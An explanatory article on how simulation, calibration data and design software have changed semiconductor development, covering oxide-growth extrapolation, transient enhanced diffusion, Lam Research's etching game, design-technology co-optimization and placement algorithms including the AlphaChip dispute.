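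*Automate And Speed Up TCAD Calibration With Expert Modules*, a Synopsys article in Semiconductor Engineering, describes how calibration fits into development. Engineers measure a test wafer, recalibrate the simulator, run a set of virtual experiments and use the results to choose the settings for the next wafer. If recalibration takes too long, the process engineers go ahead without it and the model adds little. Synopsys says its machine-learning software makes calibration more than five times as fast, cutting it to days once the test data arrive. That would let engineers use simulation in more rounds of development, but they would still need to measure a test wafer at the start of each round.

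### Inside and outside the measured range

Oxide growth on silicon shows why a well-fitted model can fail. In steam at 1,000 °C, the oxide's thickness Z after time t follows the law Z² + AZ = Bt, with textbook values for A and B. An engineer who does not know this law and has only three measurements, taken after 30, 45 and 60 minutes, might draw a straight line through the first and last and keep the middle one as a check. The line misses the middle measurement by 6 nanometers, or less than 2 percent, so it appears accurate.

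| Time in steam | True thickness (nm) | Straight line (nm) | Parabola (nm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 282.3 | 282.3 | 282.3 |
| 45 minutes | 364.5 | 358.4 | 364.5 |
| 60 minutes | 434.5 | 434.5 | 434.5 |
| 4 hours | 964 | about 1,350 | about 320 |

At four hours, the line predicts an oxide 40 percent too thick. A parabola fits all three measurements exactly but does worse, predicting a thinner oxide after four hours than after one. The check at 45 minutes revealed neither error because that time was within the measured range.

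The physical law still works at four hours because it includes the reason that oxide growth slows. But its range is limited too. In dry oxygen, the first 20 nanometers or so grow faster than the law predicts, which mattered once transistors needed oxides that thin.

Each new node takes simulators outside their calibrated range. ITRS states that simulators need recalibration for every technology generation because each one brings new materials, dopants and process conditions, and its accuracy targets apply only after recalibration. This is a modest inconvenience for OPC, which is applied to settled processes, but a more serious problem in process development, where engineers want to predict results under conditions they have not yet tried.

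### Boron that spread too fast

In the 1980s, chipmakers turned to shorter or cooler anneals to make shallower doped regions. According to the standard diffusion formula, boron should spread only about 3 nanometers in 30 minutes at 800 °C, where its diffusion coefficient is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ square centimeters per second. To process engineers' surprise, implanted boron could move tens of nanometers on real wafers, mostly early in the anneal. IBM researchers published detailed measurements in 1987.

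The cause was the silicon atoms that the implant knocks loose. Many gather in small clusters that release them when the wafer heats up, and boron then moves hundreds or thousands of times faster than usual. The effect, called transient enhanced diffusion, stops when the excess atoms have gone. SUPREM II and similar programs used the number of defects that a crystal contains at equilibrium, so they left out this excess, and a faster computer would not have corrected the error.

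Engineers using the old formula could even change the temperature in the wrong direction. Lowering the anneal temperature slows the repair of the damage more than it slows the boron, so the boron can spread farther. The loose atoms also changed how finished transistors behaved. Simulators predicted that the threshold voltage, at which a transistor turns on, would fall as the channel got shorter, but in some processes it first rose. In 1993 researchers at Bell Labs attributed the rise to damage from the implants at the two ends of the channel, which had redistributed the boron between them.

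Once experiments had revealed the mechanism, programmers could add it to the simulators, and engineers could use the simulators to design better anneals. By 2009 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called transient enhanced diffusion a traditional effect. But chipmakers had begun to use anneals lasting milliseconds, and the roadmap said the defect models again needed considerable refinement.

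### Algorithm-limited and data-limited problems

Stanojević and colleagues distinguish algorithm-limited problems from data-limited ones. A faster algorithm, more parallel hardware or a simpler formulation that loses little accuracy could solve an algorithm-limited problem. Advances in theory alone cannot solve a data-limited problem, because at least part of the work has to be experimental.

Better programs and processors were enough to make detailed simulations of silicon transistors feasible, but they are not enough for molybdenum disulfide, because researchers disagree about the material's properties, especially how its electrons interact with its vibrating atoms. A faster simulation would not settle which values for these properties are correct.

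A single project can be limited by both algorithms and measurements. When a circuit's wires are made of familiar metals, calculating their resistance and capacitance is limited mainly by the algorithms. If a chipmaker switches to ruthenium or a form of carbon, somebody first has to measure how those materials behave in very thin wires. Similarly, in 2009 ITRS considered the algorithms for simulating plasma etching mature but said that accurate prediction depended on data about chemical reactions, and that reactions between plasma and surfaces were the most neglected area.

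Calculations such as density functional theory can sometimes supply the missing data. According to the roadmap, they required too much computing for surface reactions, so it recommended experiments supported by calculation. Cheaper computing has since probably turned some data-limited problems into algorithm-limited ones. But such calculations do not always settle the matter, and they have not done so for molybdenum disulfide after more than a decade of use.

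### The Lam Research etching game

Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research used a game to study how much scarce data costs and whether an algorithm can use it better than an engineer. Each player had to find 11 settings for a plasma etch that cuts a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide. For each combination of settings, or recipe, a simulator returned a cross-sectional picture of the hole and six measurements, such as its depth, its width at the top and how much of the protective mask remained. All six measurements had to meet their targets.

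The game charged $1,000 per recipe for the wafer and measurements, plus $1,000 per batch for running the machine. Lam based these prices on its actual costs. The player who reached the target for the least money won. Random guessing was impractical, since only about one of 35,000 random recipes met the target.

Six process engineers with doctorates took part, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. Three people with no relevant experience also played. The engineers usually submitted four recipes at a time and changed only one or two settings in 95 percent of their choices. They improved quickly at first, then struggled to meet all six targets together. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones for the same progress. The best senior engineer reached the target for $105,000, enough for 84 recipes in batches of four.

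The computer players used Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of how the settings affect the result and how uncertain its predictions are. The method chooses a recipe that is predicted to work well or to improve the model, updates the model with the result, and repeats. Lam tried three versions with different statistical models and ran each 100 times. Each run began with 32 scattered recipes and no knowledge of etching, then continued one recipe at a time. To save computing time, Lam stopped any run whose cost reached $105,000 without success.

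Only 13 of the 300 runs beat the expert. Lam let one other run continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000. The algorithms could solve the problem, but they needed far too many wafers.

In the second part of the game, the expert made the first moves. The algorithm then received the expert's data up to one of five handover points, labeled A to E, along with a narrower range of settings to search, and chose every recipe from there. Results improved considerably, even at the earliest handover.

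| Share of runs that beat the expert | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Algorithm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | under 1% | 2% | 11% |
| Expert until point A, then algorithm | 20% | 43% | 42% |

Handing over at point A still raised the cost more often than it lowered it. All three algorithms did best when they took over at point C. The third algorithm, which used a Gaussian process as its statistical model, had a median total cost of $52,000 there, including the expert's share, which was just under half of what the expert spent alone. After point C, costs rose again because the expert's further experiments added expense without helping the algorithm much.

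Part of the gain came from the narrower range, where 0.27 percent of random recipes met the target, 90 times the share in the full range. The expert's knowledge of where not to look had therefore greatly improved the odds before the algorithm analyzed any data.

The algorithms also had two disadvantages. They could not use the cross-section pictures, and they paid $2,000 per recipe because they submitted one at a time, while an engineer submitting four together paid $1,250 per recipe. Kanarik and colleagues suggest that an algorithm that started with some knowledge of etching might compete with the combined strategy. The game is therefore good evidence that an algorithm starting with no such knowledge wastes wafers, but weaker evidence about one that starts with what the engineers knew.

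### Simulated wafers

Players in the game etched only simulated wafers. Lam's team had adjusted the simulator until it qualitatively reproduced real etching data. This made the game resemble an engineer's task, but the simulator was not accurate enough to find a recipe for a factory. The abstract of *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, a later talk about the study, calls the virtual environment "not precisely predictive".

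Simulation made sense because real wafers, machines and measurements vary, and Lam would have had to repeat each strategy many times to separate its effect from that noise. At the game's prices, the 35,000 random recipes alone would have cost at least $35 million on real wafers. On the simulator, each recipe took less than ten minutes.

The ranking of the strategies is more likely to hold in a real laboratory than the exact saving. Kanarik and colleagues list noise, machine drift and the tightness of the targets among the factors that could change the best moment to hand over, and an engineer would not know that moment in advance. The headline saving also depends on one expert's game. Handovers from other engineers showed the same fall and then rise in cost, but the amount saved varied.

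The prices show how much an accurate simulator would be worth. If Lam's program had matched a real etching machine closely enough, an engineer could have done the searching in simulation for almost no money and used wafers only to confirm the result.

### The case for virtual fabs

Many researchers and software companies expect simulators to get much closer to that point. They are building virtual fabs, which are programs that apply each manufacturing step in turn to a three-dimensional model of the chip.

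A virtual fab can, for example, simulate self-aligned double patterning. Suppose the temporary lines are 20 nanometers wide and repeat every 80 nanometers, and the film on their sides is 20 nanometers thick. When the temporary lines are removed, the film remains as walls with 20-nanometer gaps between them. If the film is 21 nanometers thick, every second gap shrinks to 18 nanometers. The program can calculate that narrowing the temporary lines to 19 nanometers would make all the gaps 19 nanometers wide. It can test thousands of such combinations without a wafer, but someone still has to measure how thick a film the machine deposits.

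Simulation is also better than test wafers for answering some questions. ITRS points out that engineers can easily make one exact change to a simulated transistor, such as rearranging its dopant atoms, and calculate the effect. Making and measuring the same change in a real transistor is very difficult, if possible at all. For this purpose, a calibrated model only has to predict the direction and size of the effect correctly, not the transistor's absolute performance.

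*Virtualization as a New Scaling Law for Semiconductor Devices Beyond Geometric Scaling*, a 2026 review, describes a factory in which programs propose, run and revise most experiments virtually, while physical runs become "sparse, information-rich probes for calibration and validation". Even in this forecast, engineers would still need some wafers to check the model, though fewer than before.

Recent results show progress toward this, though much of the evidence comes from vendors or concerns computing time. Lam Research's *Process Model Precision* reports that a calibrated virtual fab reproduced the shapes of FinFETs to within a nanometer. In November, DIGITIMES's *AI助攻半導體製程模擬參數僅需10秒 工研院IonTwin技術獲一線廠採用* (2026) reported that IonTwin, a digital twin of ion implantation from Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute, cuts the time needed to generate simulation parameters from four or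 five hours to 10 seconds, and that leading manufacturers have adopted it. This makes simulations faster to prepare, but the number of wafers saved depends on how often the simulation is right.

Algorithms for finding recipes have improved too. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) scores etch recipes on the same six measures as Lam's game. In numerical experiments, its method produced a hole 2,256 nanometers deep, within the target range of 2,250 to 2,750, and etched it fast enough. But a hole 0.3 percent shallower would fail, and ordinary variation in a real etching machine could easily cause that.

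Another approach keeps the physical simulator and tries to calibrate it with as few wafers as possible. *Real-to-Sim Calibration of Bosch Etching Simulators with Few-Shot XSEM Data* (2026) does this for Bosch etching, which cuts deep trenches by alternating between etching and coating the walls. Each measurement requires an expensive cross-section image, and a neural network that predicts the result directly from the settings would need many of them. It also would not capture how the trench changes shape during the process. A simulator already models much of that change, so a few images may be enough to calibrate it.

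*Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) describes an algorithm that chose experiments on real wafers, rather than in simulation, to find laser settings for cutting a finished wafer into separate chips. The team first ran the search on bare silicon, then on production wafers 53 micrometers thick with layers of metal and insulator. The second search started from what the statistical model had learned in the first, much as Kanarik and colleagues had suggested. Experts still decided how to weigh the competing goals. On the production wafers, pieces also broke off the chips, a serious problem that the first search had not included. The team had to add this failure to the model and make further cuts so that the algorithm could learn which settings caused it.

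## Designing circuits and process together

When a pattern prints badly or a new transistor turns out too slow, engineers can change the circuit layout as well as the manufacturing process. Chipmakers long developed the two separately, but since the 2000s they have increasingly developed them together, which they call design-technology co-optimization (DTCO). By some estimates, DTCO now accounts for half or more of the gain in transistor density from one node to the next.

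### The rulebook between two teams

Process engineers used to give circuit designers a list of design rules, such as the smallest allowed wire width and the smallest gap between wires. Designers could draw anything that obeyed the rules. *Simplify to Survive*, which Liebmann, Pileggi and colleagues wrote at IBM and PDF Solutions as the industry prepared for the 32-nanometer node, explains why this suited a business that wanted a new node every two years. Designers had to start work before the process was ready, so the two teams negotiated the rules early. Process engineers then worked to make the agreed dimensions printable while designers drew to them.

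Such rules rely on a wider gap always being at least as safe as a narrower one. This stopped being true with tilted light, because an angle that suits one pitch can print a slightly larger pitch badly. A gap can also be too wide for the lines beside it to help each other print but too narrow to hold an assist feature. Engineers had to ban these "forbidden pitches". The minimum gap, once a single number, came to depend on the widths of several neighboring wires.

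Even the longer rulebooks did not prevent every printing failure. Jhaveri, Rovner and colleagues (2007) report in *Maximization of layout printability/manufacturability by extreme layout regularity* that below 100 nanometers, layouts that obeyed every rule tended to contain patterns that would not print reliably. The rules also banned some useful layouts that would have printed well.

Liebmann and colleagues considered it infeasible for designers to simulate how each layout would print, except in a few cases, such as adjusting the wiring late in a design. Only lithography and polishing had reasonably accurate models, and engineers would have had to calibrate even those to a process that was still changing.

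### Fewer permitted shapes

Restrictive design rules list what designers may draw instead of what they may not. Typically, all the lines in a layer run in one direction along evenly spaced positions called tracks, and contacts sit only at points on a grid.

Designers build most of a processor from copies of logic cells, small blocks of transistors and wires that each perform one operation, placed in rows. Suppose a transistor at the lower left of a cell has to connect to one at the upper right. Without the restriction, a designer can draw one L-shaped wire in the first metal layer. If that layer allows only horizontal lines, the wire has to run sideways, go up through a via (a vertical connection between layers) to the second layer, run toward the top edge of the cell and come back down through another via. The two vias add resistance and can fail, and the detour takes up space in the second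 layer.

In return, the process team no longer has to print the corner, and can tune the light source to one direction and one pitch. Mask correction also becomes much simpler. For free-form layouts, a correction table covering three lines and three gaps could need a million entries. With one width and one pitch, each of the three nearest tracks on each side is either filled or empty, so there are only 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Line ends add more cases, but engineers can still print and measure nearly all of them.

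Liebmann and colleagues tested the idea by redesigning IBM's 65-nanometer PowerPC 405 processor core with a restricted layout, keeping the total area and clock speed the same. They then shrank the original and restricted layouts to 45-nanometer dimensions, to make printing harder, and simulated both with errors in focus, dose and mask size. The original layout had 1,691 weak spots, nearly all of them places where the gap between wires became too narrow, while the restricted layout had none. In a comparison of one logic function, the simulated variation in the transistors' channel length also fell, from 4.1 to 3.5 nanometers.

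The size of chips made under such rules, which many designers expected to be larger, should be compared with the smallest free-form layout that prints reliably. That layout is larger than the smallest one that free-form rules allow. EE Journal (2008) describes experiments with the one-directional layouts promoted by the company Tela, in which removing the weak spots from two-directional cells required looser spacing and made the cells 10 to 15 percent larger.

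In the PowerPC core, the logic that performs calculations took up 25 percent less area after the redesign, even though its wires were farther apart. About 70 percent of the reduction came from using cells designed for this processor instead of a standard library meant for many chips, so regular lines were not the main reason. Another 25 percent of the reduction came from tighter spacing, which engineers could allow because they knew exactly which patterns would appear. PDF Solutions owned the design method, and the printing results come from simulation, so the study is better evidence that restricted layouts can be compact than of how much they improve yield.

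The strictest rules also had drawbacks. They left no room for spare contacts, which protect a chip if one contact fails, and they ruled out wide wires to carry power. For 32-nanometer chips, the team allowed both, along with short stretches of wire in the other direction.

### One cycle of co-optimization

Memory designers had long worked more closely with process engineers than logic designers had. A chip repeats the same SRAM cell, the basic unit of its fast on-chip memory, millions of times, so it was worth tuning one layout and its process together through simulation and repeated test wafers. Logic uses many different cells, and engineers have to judge a change by its effect on a whole circuit. According to Synopsys' *How DTCO Advances the Chip Design Process*, designers' feedback often arrived too late to influence the process.

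Simulation can provide some of that feedback before a process exists. *Gate-All-Around Technology is Coming* (Moroz and Svizhenko, 2023) describes a three-day flow at Synopsys. Engineers first propose a transistor, a cell layout and wiring dimensions. TCAD programs simulate the transistor, and another program reduces the results to a compact model for simulating circuits.

Software then builds each cell in three dimensions and calculates the resistance and capacitance of its wires. Stanojević and colleagues warn that this step can count the capacitance next to the transistor twice, once in the compact model and once in the wiring. The results are used to calculate the speed and power of every cell. Finally, layout software arranges the cells into a test circuit, and engineers check its area, speed and power. They then revise the transistor, the cells or both, and repeat the process.

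Guichard and colleagues give an example with a ring oscillator, a loop of logic gates that switches continuously and is often used to measure speed. Raising the dose of an implant shortened the delay but increased power consumption. A process engineer looking at one transistor would see only a change in its current and could not judge whether a circuit designer would want it.

Removing a fin from a transistor shows why both sides have to change. To a first approximation,

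delay ∝ capacitance × voltage / current

energy per switch ∝ capacitance × voltage²

Suppose a transistor has three fins, each adding 20 units of capacitance and supplying 1 unit of current. The wiring adds another 40 units of capacitance, and the voltage is constant.

| Hypothetical design | Capacitance | Current | Delay | Energy per switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three fins | 100 | 3 | 33.3 | 100 |
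| Two fins | 80 | 2 | 40 | 80 |
| Two fins, shorter wires | 75 | 2 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Two better fins, shorter wires | 75 | 2.25 | 33.3 | 75 |

Removing a fin saves energy but makes the circuit 20 percent slower. The circuit designers can then make the cell shorter, which shortens the wires and recovers some of the speed. If the process team can also get 12.5 percent more current from each fin, the circuit is as fast as before, uses a quarter less energy and takes up less space, which neither team could have achieved alone.

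TSMC's *What is DTCO?* lists fin removal among the company's successes at 7 nanometers. TSMC had required all fins on a chip to follow a single grid. Allowing local grids reduced unwanted resistance and capacitance enough that cells needed fewer fins. TSMC also says that some ideas are too aggressive for the available technology and others are less useful than they first seemed. The remaining ideas go through many more rounds of adjustment to find conditions that give a high yield.

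### Shorter cells without finer lines

All the cells in a row have the same height, which engineers count in wiring tracks:

cell height = number of tracks × wiring pitch

A cell's width is its number of gate columns times the gate pitch, the distance from one transistor gate to the next. If the wiring pitch is 40 nanometers, a cell of 7.5 tracks is 300 nanometers high and one of 6 tracks is 240. At the same width, the shorter cell is 20 percent smaller, so 25 percent more cells fit in the same area without the scanner having to print anything finer.

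Cadence, which sells design software, explains why chipmakers needed such savings at 3 nanometers. With the gate pitch stuck at 42 nanometers, reducing the wiring pitch from 32 to 21 nanometers cut the area by only a third, when the goal was half. A 6-track cell would shrink from 192 to 126 nanometers in height. Halving the height to 96 nanometers would require a cell of about 4.6 tracks.

imec's *Logic CMOS scaling* sets out a similar path, from 6 tracks with two fins per transistor to 5 tracks with nanosheets, which are thin horizontal channels surrounded by the gate. Cells of 4 tracks would follow, possibly with the two types of transistor stacked on top of each other. Going from 5 tracks to 4 should save 20 percent, and Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec enables tight standard cell boundary scaling* reports a gain of 21 percent for one design.

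A cell needs room for its transistors, power lines and connections, so designers can't remove a track without freeing up space. Applied Materials' *New Ways to Shrink Master Class* (2022) lists process changes that do this. Taller, more uniform fins carry more current, so two can replace three. The contact to the gate can sit above the fins instead of beside them. Moving the power lines to the back of the wafer could raise density by about 6 to 30 percent, depending on the method. Separating neighboring cells with one unused gate instead of two makes them narrower, which saves a quarter of the area for a small cell that was four gate pitches wide.

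Each of these steps works only once. Cadence calls removing a track a "one-time gain", whereas chipmakers could shrink pitches again at every node. Removing fins also eventually makes circuits too slow. In *Semiconductor Industry*, a talk about TSMC's technology, Kevin Zhang (2024) says that going below two fins would have slowed circuits severely. TSMC responded at 3 nanometers by letting designers mix cells with different numbers of fins. For high-performance chips, it even made cells taller and the gate pitch wider. SemiWiki reports that these and other small changes made a test processor core 12 percent faster than on TSMC's basic 3-nanometer process, at slightly higher power.

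### How much of the density gain came from co-optimization

The most detailed public estimate is for Intel 4, the successor to Intel 7. WikiChip Fuse's *A Look At Intel 4 Process Technology* calculates that the smaller pitches alone would have raised density by a factor of 1.22. The total increase was a factor of 1.83, which leaves a factor of 1.5 for DTCO. The article attributes 11.5 percent to removing unused space between the two types of transistor and 25 percent to using three fins instead of four. If both figures are reductions in area, together they give almost exactly the factor of 1.5.

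| Change from Intel 7 to Intel 4 | Density multiplied by | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller pitches | 1.22 | 33% |
| Less space between transistor types | 1.13 | 20% |
| Three fins instead of four | 1.33 | 47% |

Two-thirds of the gain therefore came from rearranging the cell. But Intel could remove the fin only because its new transistors delivered 25 to 30 percent more current. If the fins are similar in size, three new ones supply about as much current as 3.8 old ones. Part of the gain attributed to DTCO therefore depended on better transistors.

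Other estimates are less specific. In 2022 Applied Materials said that DTCO was driving "as much as half" of the increase in logic density, and cited a chipmaker's forecast that it would provide about half in the future. The company sells equipment for these changes and defines DTCO broadly enough to include the switch to nanosheets. Imec's Geert Hellings says in eeNews Europe's *imec shows double row CFET standard cell for A7 process node* that the share has been growing since the 7-nanometer node, but gives no figure.

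TSMC reports that its 7-nanometer process has more than 1.6 times the logic density of its 10-nanometer one, but does not say how much of the gain came from DTCO. Zhang said he did not know how much of a more than hundredfold increase in SRAM density came from process and how much from design. The total gains are also uncertain, as Angstronomics' *The Truth of TSMC 5nm* found that TSMC had given figures ranging from 1.7 to 1.84 times for the gain from 7 to 5 nanometers.

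A reasonable estimate is that about half of the density gain at recent nodes comes from changes other than finer printing, with Intel 4 toward the high end. The share may rise further. In *Design-Technology Co-Optimization / System-Technology Co-Optimization*, Moroz expects features to stop shrinking after the 2-nanometer node, while density keeps rising by about 20 percent a year for at least a decade. Density would then increase about sixfold in ten years, with nearly all of the gain coming from these other changes. Moroz works at Synopsys, which sells software for making them.

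### More options to search, fewer shapes to draw

Computing let engineers compare designs that nobody could have built one by one. In a 2023 study, Moroz and Svizhenko examined wiring for stacked transistors, which no chipmaker had put into production. They compared 12 combinations of two pitches for the first metal layer, three pitches for the second, and two metals. A combined measure of power, speed and area varied by about 50 percent across the combinations. Halving the pitch of the first layer helped a great deal because wires could reach the transistors more easily. In the low-power version, a coarser second layer was slightly better than a finer one because its wires had lower resistance and capacitance.

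The same study found that reducing cells to 4 tracks mattered more for logic than stacking the transistors, although stacking halved the area of SRAM. If this is right, it could keep a chipmaker from spending years on the wrong change. But calibration is a problem here too. Wu and Diaz note that companies rarely have enough experimental data when they make these early choices.

In *IEDM*, a report on a conference talk by Liebmann, McLellan (2020) describes evaluating each process idea through cells and complete circuits as more complex and expensive than the old approach of finishing a process and then handing designers the rules.

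Some of the improvement came from restricting the shapes designers could draw, which requires little computing. The restrictions keep layouts free of shapes unlike those in a mask model's calibration set, and leave engineers fewer patterns to measure. The team that redesigned the PowerPC core removed its 1,691 weak spots by leaving out the shapes that caused them, so it did not need a better resist model.

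## Design software: computers used to design their successors

Before a factory can print a chip, someone has to decide where every transistor and wire will go. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, few enough for a small team to draw by hand. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion, which would take about 2,500 years to draw at one transistor a second. Electronic design automation (EDA) software now does nearly all of this work. It has also replaced many physical trials by testing much of a circuit before anyone builds it.

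### From red film to written descriptions

In the early 1970s, draftsmen drew a layout at several hundred times its final size and cut the shapes into sheets of red film with a knife. A camera then reduced each sheet to make a mask. Computers first replaced hand cutting. Designers traced their drawings on a digitizing table, and a computer used the stored shapes to control the mask-making machine. People still chose every shape.

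Engineers used to test a new circuit by building it from separate components on a board. The board behaved differently from the chip because the chip's tiny transistors and short wires store far less charge. SPICE, which Laurence Nagel and Donald Pederson developed at Berkeley in the early 1970s, replaced the board with a calculation. The currents flowing into any junction of a circuit must add up to zero, so SPICE sets up an equation for each junction and solves the equations together for the voltages, one small time step after another. Its transistor formulas need coefficients derived from measurements, but engineers can reuse those coefficients for every circuit made with the same process.

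The next change needed little computing. In the late 1970s, Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox taught students to design chips with a few simple rules that gave dimensions as multiples of one length, λ. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide. A designer could move to a finer process by changing the value of λ, without knowing how the factory worked. The method separated design from manufacturing. Design-technology co-optimization has since partly reversed that separation.

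Placement and routing programs then took over the drawing, arranging ready-made logic cells in rows and finding paths for the wires between them. From the late 1980s, logic synthesis programs also chose the cells. An engineer writes a register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies what each storage element should hold after the next clock tick. One line of it may add two 32-bit numbers. The synthesis program turns that line into a small, slow adder or a larger, faster one, depending on how much time the rest of the circuit allows.

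Formal checking replaced some of the testing. A multiplier for 64-bit numbers has 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of inputs, too many for a simulator to try. A formal program can prove that the circuit gives the right answer for every pair. Intel had reason to use such methods after 1994, when a few missing table entries made its Pentium processor divide some numbers incorrectly and led to a $475 million charge. Formal programs now routinely prove that the synthesized gates match the RTL description, but this can't show that the engineer described the right circuit.

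### Placing blocks by simulated annealing

A placement program can't try every arrangement either. The number of ways to order 133 blocks has more than 200 digits. One solution is simulated annealing, which three IBM researchers, Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi, published in 1983 and named after the slow cooling of metal. The program makes a random change and calculates how much the cost rises, Δ. It keeps every change that doesn't raise the cost. It keeps a worse one with probability

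P = exp(−Δ / T)

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers.

Suppose blocks A, B and C stand in a row beside a fixed contact pad. Three wires join A to B, and two join C to the pad. The program tries to minimize the total length of wire, measured in block positions, and can swap only neighboring blocks.

| Order, starting at the pad | A–B wires | C–pad wires | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
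| A, B, C | 3 × 1 | 2 × 3 | 9 |
| A, C, B | 3 × 2 | 2 × 2 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 3 × 1 | 2 × 1 | 5 |

No single swap improves the first arrangement, so a program that accepted only improvements would never reach the best one. At a temperature of 1, annealing has a 37 percent chance of accepting a swap that raises the cost from 9 to 10, and the next swap can lower it to 5. At a temperature of 0.1, the chance of accepting the first swap is about 1 in 22,000. The program therefore starts at a high temperature so that it can leave poor arrangements, then lowers the temperature so that it is likely to keep a good one.

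Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe a modern version for macros, the large blocks on a chip, such as memory arrays. Its cost function is

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

with each term on a normalized scale. Density penalizes crowded areas, and congestion penalizes places where too many wires would have to cross. The program swaps, moves, shuffles or mirrors macros. At the starting temperature of 0.005, it accepts 82 percent of the changes that raise the cost by 0.001. After less than a fifth of the run, it accepts only 14 percent of them.

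For a processor with 133 macros, 80 copies of the program each try about 48 million changes. Nine times during the run, the program replaces all 80 layouts with copies of the best eight. The run takes about 11 hours on an older Intel server processor and about 3 on a newer AMD one.

### What one chip would have cost

ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2011 Edition Design* (2011) estimates how much advances in design saved. It puts the cost of designing the hardware of a typical large chip for portable devices at $25.7 million in 2011. Without the advances between 1993 and 2009, the cost would have been about $7.7 billion. The method is simple:

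design cost = gates on the chip × yearly cost per engineer / gates designed per engineer per year

The chip had 48.9 million logic gates. At 1.2 million gates per engineer per year, the design took about 41 engineer-years, at about $630,000 per engineer-year, including software. The higher estimate uses the market research firm Gartner Dataquest's 1990 figure of 4,000 gates per engineer per year, which raises the total to more than 12,000 engineer-years. The 300-fold saving is just the ratio of the two productivity figures. ITRS's *2001 Design* (2001) gave $15 million and $342 million for an earlier chip, a 23-fold saving that also matches the growth in productivity since 1990.

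ITRS lists the advances behind the 300-fold increase, so it is possible to calculate how much of it came from software.

| Change, 1990–2009 | Productivity multiplied by | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing finished blocks | 18.5 | 51% |
| Filling chips with identical cores | 2 | 12% |
| Better design and checking software | 5 | 28% |
| Engineers who take a block from description to layout | 1.6 | 9% |

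Most of the increase came from reusing existing designs. Software helped with this too, since synthesis can adapt a block's description to a new process and other tools help engineers check that old blocks work together. The estimate also leaves out gains from SPICE and automatic layout, which engineers already had in 1990.

The underlying data are weak. *DAC 2011* (2011), market research firm Semico's comment on that year's main design software conference, relays a complaint that the cost chart relied on one company's data for a single design. ITRS itself cites a Japanese estimate of 1999 productivity that was 6 to 12 times as high as Gartner's. The $7.7 billion chip is also hypothetical, since without the advances companies would have made simpler phone chips rather than pay that much to design one.

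### The productivity gap and the shift to checking

Design productivity grew 300-fold from 1990 to 2011, or 31 percent a year, but the number of transistors available grew faster. The ITRS calls this the design productivity gap. If transistors per chip double every two years, they grow by 41 percent a year, or about 1,450-fold over the same period. Using them all would then take nearly five times as many engineers per chip as in 1990. Without reuse and copied cores, productivity would have grown only eightfold, and the same chip would take about 180 times as many engineers.

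Designers narrowed the gap by filling chips with memory and identical cores, but those cores are useful only if someone writes programs for them. ITRS put the cost of software for its 2011 chip at another $14.1 million. It estimated that demand for software was doubling every 10 months, while the productivity of programmers writing hardware-dependent software doubled only every five years.

Much of the remaining hardware work shifted from design to verification, which means checking that the design does what it should. In 2011 the ITRS called verification a bottleneck that had reached "crisis proportions". Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, a survey of 604 people working on chip projects, found that verification takes roughly half of project time.

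The surveys also track first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured chips need no redesign. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that this share stayed fairly stable for most of the past 20 years, so better checking roughly kept pace with more complex chips. It then fell from 32 percent in 2020 to 24 percent in 2022 and 14 percent in 2024, according to Flaherty's *Astonishing and shocking drop in first silicon success*.

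Part of that fall may come from a change in how Siemens EDA recruited participants in 2024, but the company used the same method in 2026 and found a further decline. Siemens sells verification software, so it benefits from concern about the problem, but its explanation is plausible. Many failures now come from interactions between circuits, built-in software and power management. Different teams check these parts separately, and sometimes nobody has written down how they should work together, so even a faster simulator or a formal proof can't check that they do.

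### Google's placement method and its critics

In 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a neural network could place macros in under six hours, with results that matched or beat human experts' layouts. The network places one macro at a time on a grid. When all are in place, a program calculates a score much like the one used for annealing, and training rewards the network for lowering it. Google says it has used the method, now called AlphaChip, on several generations of its AI processors.

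Outsiders have had trouble checking the results because, as of November 2025, Google had not fully released its data and code. A separate team at Google found in 2022 that well-tuned annealing did better, and an earlier study by Cheng, Kahng and others reached a similar conclusion. Google's researchers objected that the Cheng and Kahng study had used older manufacturing processes and too little computing power, and had not first trained the network on other chips.

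Cheng and colleagues repeated the work using a network pretrained by Google, twice the suggested training, and a 7-nanometer academic process. They compared the methods using three designs on each of three processes. Annealing achieved a lower cost-function value than AlphaChip in six of the nine cases and shorter wires in seven, but AlphaChip had better timing in six. A commercial program from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight.

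| | AlphaChip | Annealing | Cadence | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated cost | 0.970 | 0.878 | 1.024 | 1.263 |
| Length of finished wires (m) | 33.2 | 28.9 | 23.1 | 25.9 |
| Total signal delay beyond the limit (ns) | 1,487 | 3,013 | 356 | 322 |
| Computing (CPU-hours) | 21,507 | 896 | 2.6 | – |

The experts, who took less than 12 hours per design, had the best timing but the worst calculated score, while annealing had the best score and the worst timing. Both algorithms were minimizing this score, which was a quick but poor substitute for the results that matter. In 30 good layouts of another processor, Cheng and colleagues found almost no correlation between the score and the final timing, so more computing would have improved the score but not necessarily the chip.

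Cheng and colleagues are a party to the dispute. They also left out a newer version of Google's program that includes a conventional placement method, because they wanted to test the original claim. But they published their scripts and test designs, and the public evidence supports them. The network has not shown a general advantage over older methods, and it uses far more computing. It may work better on Google's private designs.

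### Optimizers and agents

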